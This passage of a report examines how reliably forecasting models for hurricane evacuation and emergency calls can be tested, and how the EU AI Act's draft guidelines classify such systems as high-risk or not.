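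Raeth and Ludwig also suggest comparing the cost a manager would expect from following a model's forecasts with the actual cost. If the forecasts imply a cost of $300,000 over a season and the actual cost is $600,000, the model's probabilities are misleading for that decision, even if its RMSE is low.

Even if a model passed all these tests, its reliability would remain in considerable doubt because there are so few disasters to test it on. If a model avoided serious failure in all 12 of Florida's hurricanes, and the storms were independent, its true failure rate could still be as high as 22% (at 95% confidence). Showing that the rate was below 5% would take 59 hurricanes without a failure. Agencies can collect enough evidence to open a road shoulder to traffic on a model's advice, because a mistake does little harm and they can watch the road and correct it. They can't collect enough to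 rely on a model when deciding not to evacuate a city.

### Standards and law

No official standard seems to set a minimum accuracy for evacuation or call forecasts. The traffic-volume thresholds for opening shoulders set how busy a road must be before they are opened, but not how reliable a forecast of that volume must be.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to regulating these systems. The Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if its purpose is to evaluate emergency calls, dispatch emergency services or set their priorities. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that a system that predicts where people will need help is covered only if its purpose is to decide when or where to send responders.

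| Example in the draft | Classification |
|---|---|
| Ranking emergency calls by urgency | High-risk |
| Predicting a wildfire's spread and clearly recommending where to send staff | High-risk |
| General forecasting of floods or wildfires | Not high-risk |
| Analyzing weather risks before an emergency, for analysts and a commander to check | Exempt, as preparatory work |
| Analyzing traffic flow without directly changing traffic controls | Not high-risk |
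| Monitoring traffic and adjusting traffic lights | High-risk, if the operator is officially a critical entity |

By this reasoning, a forecast of call volume used only to staff a phone line would probably fall outside the high-risk category, as would a traffic forecast that a manager reads on a screen. The same traffic model might well be high-risk if it opened lanes automatically. A program that ranked neighborhoods for rescue crews to search would probably be high-risk.

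The boundary is hard to draw because staff also make the final decision in the draft's high-risk wildfire example. The classification seems to depend on whether the system recommends a deployment or only supplies information for someone else's assessment. The Commission says a developer can't avoid the high-risk category just by requiring human involvement.

The guidelines are still a draft and wouldn't be binding even in final form. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. A July 2026 amendment also postponed the rules for these uses, and Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the new date as December 2, 2027. The rules won't govern a Florida county's own use of a model, but an American company that sells a dispatch system in the EU would have to comply. The Act requires high-risk systems to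 reach an appropriate level of accuracy but doesn't give a figure.
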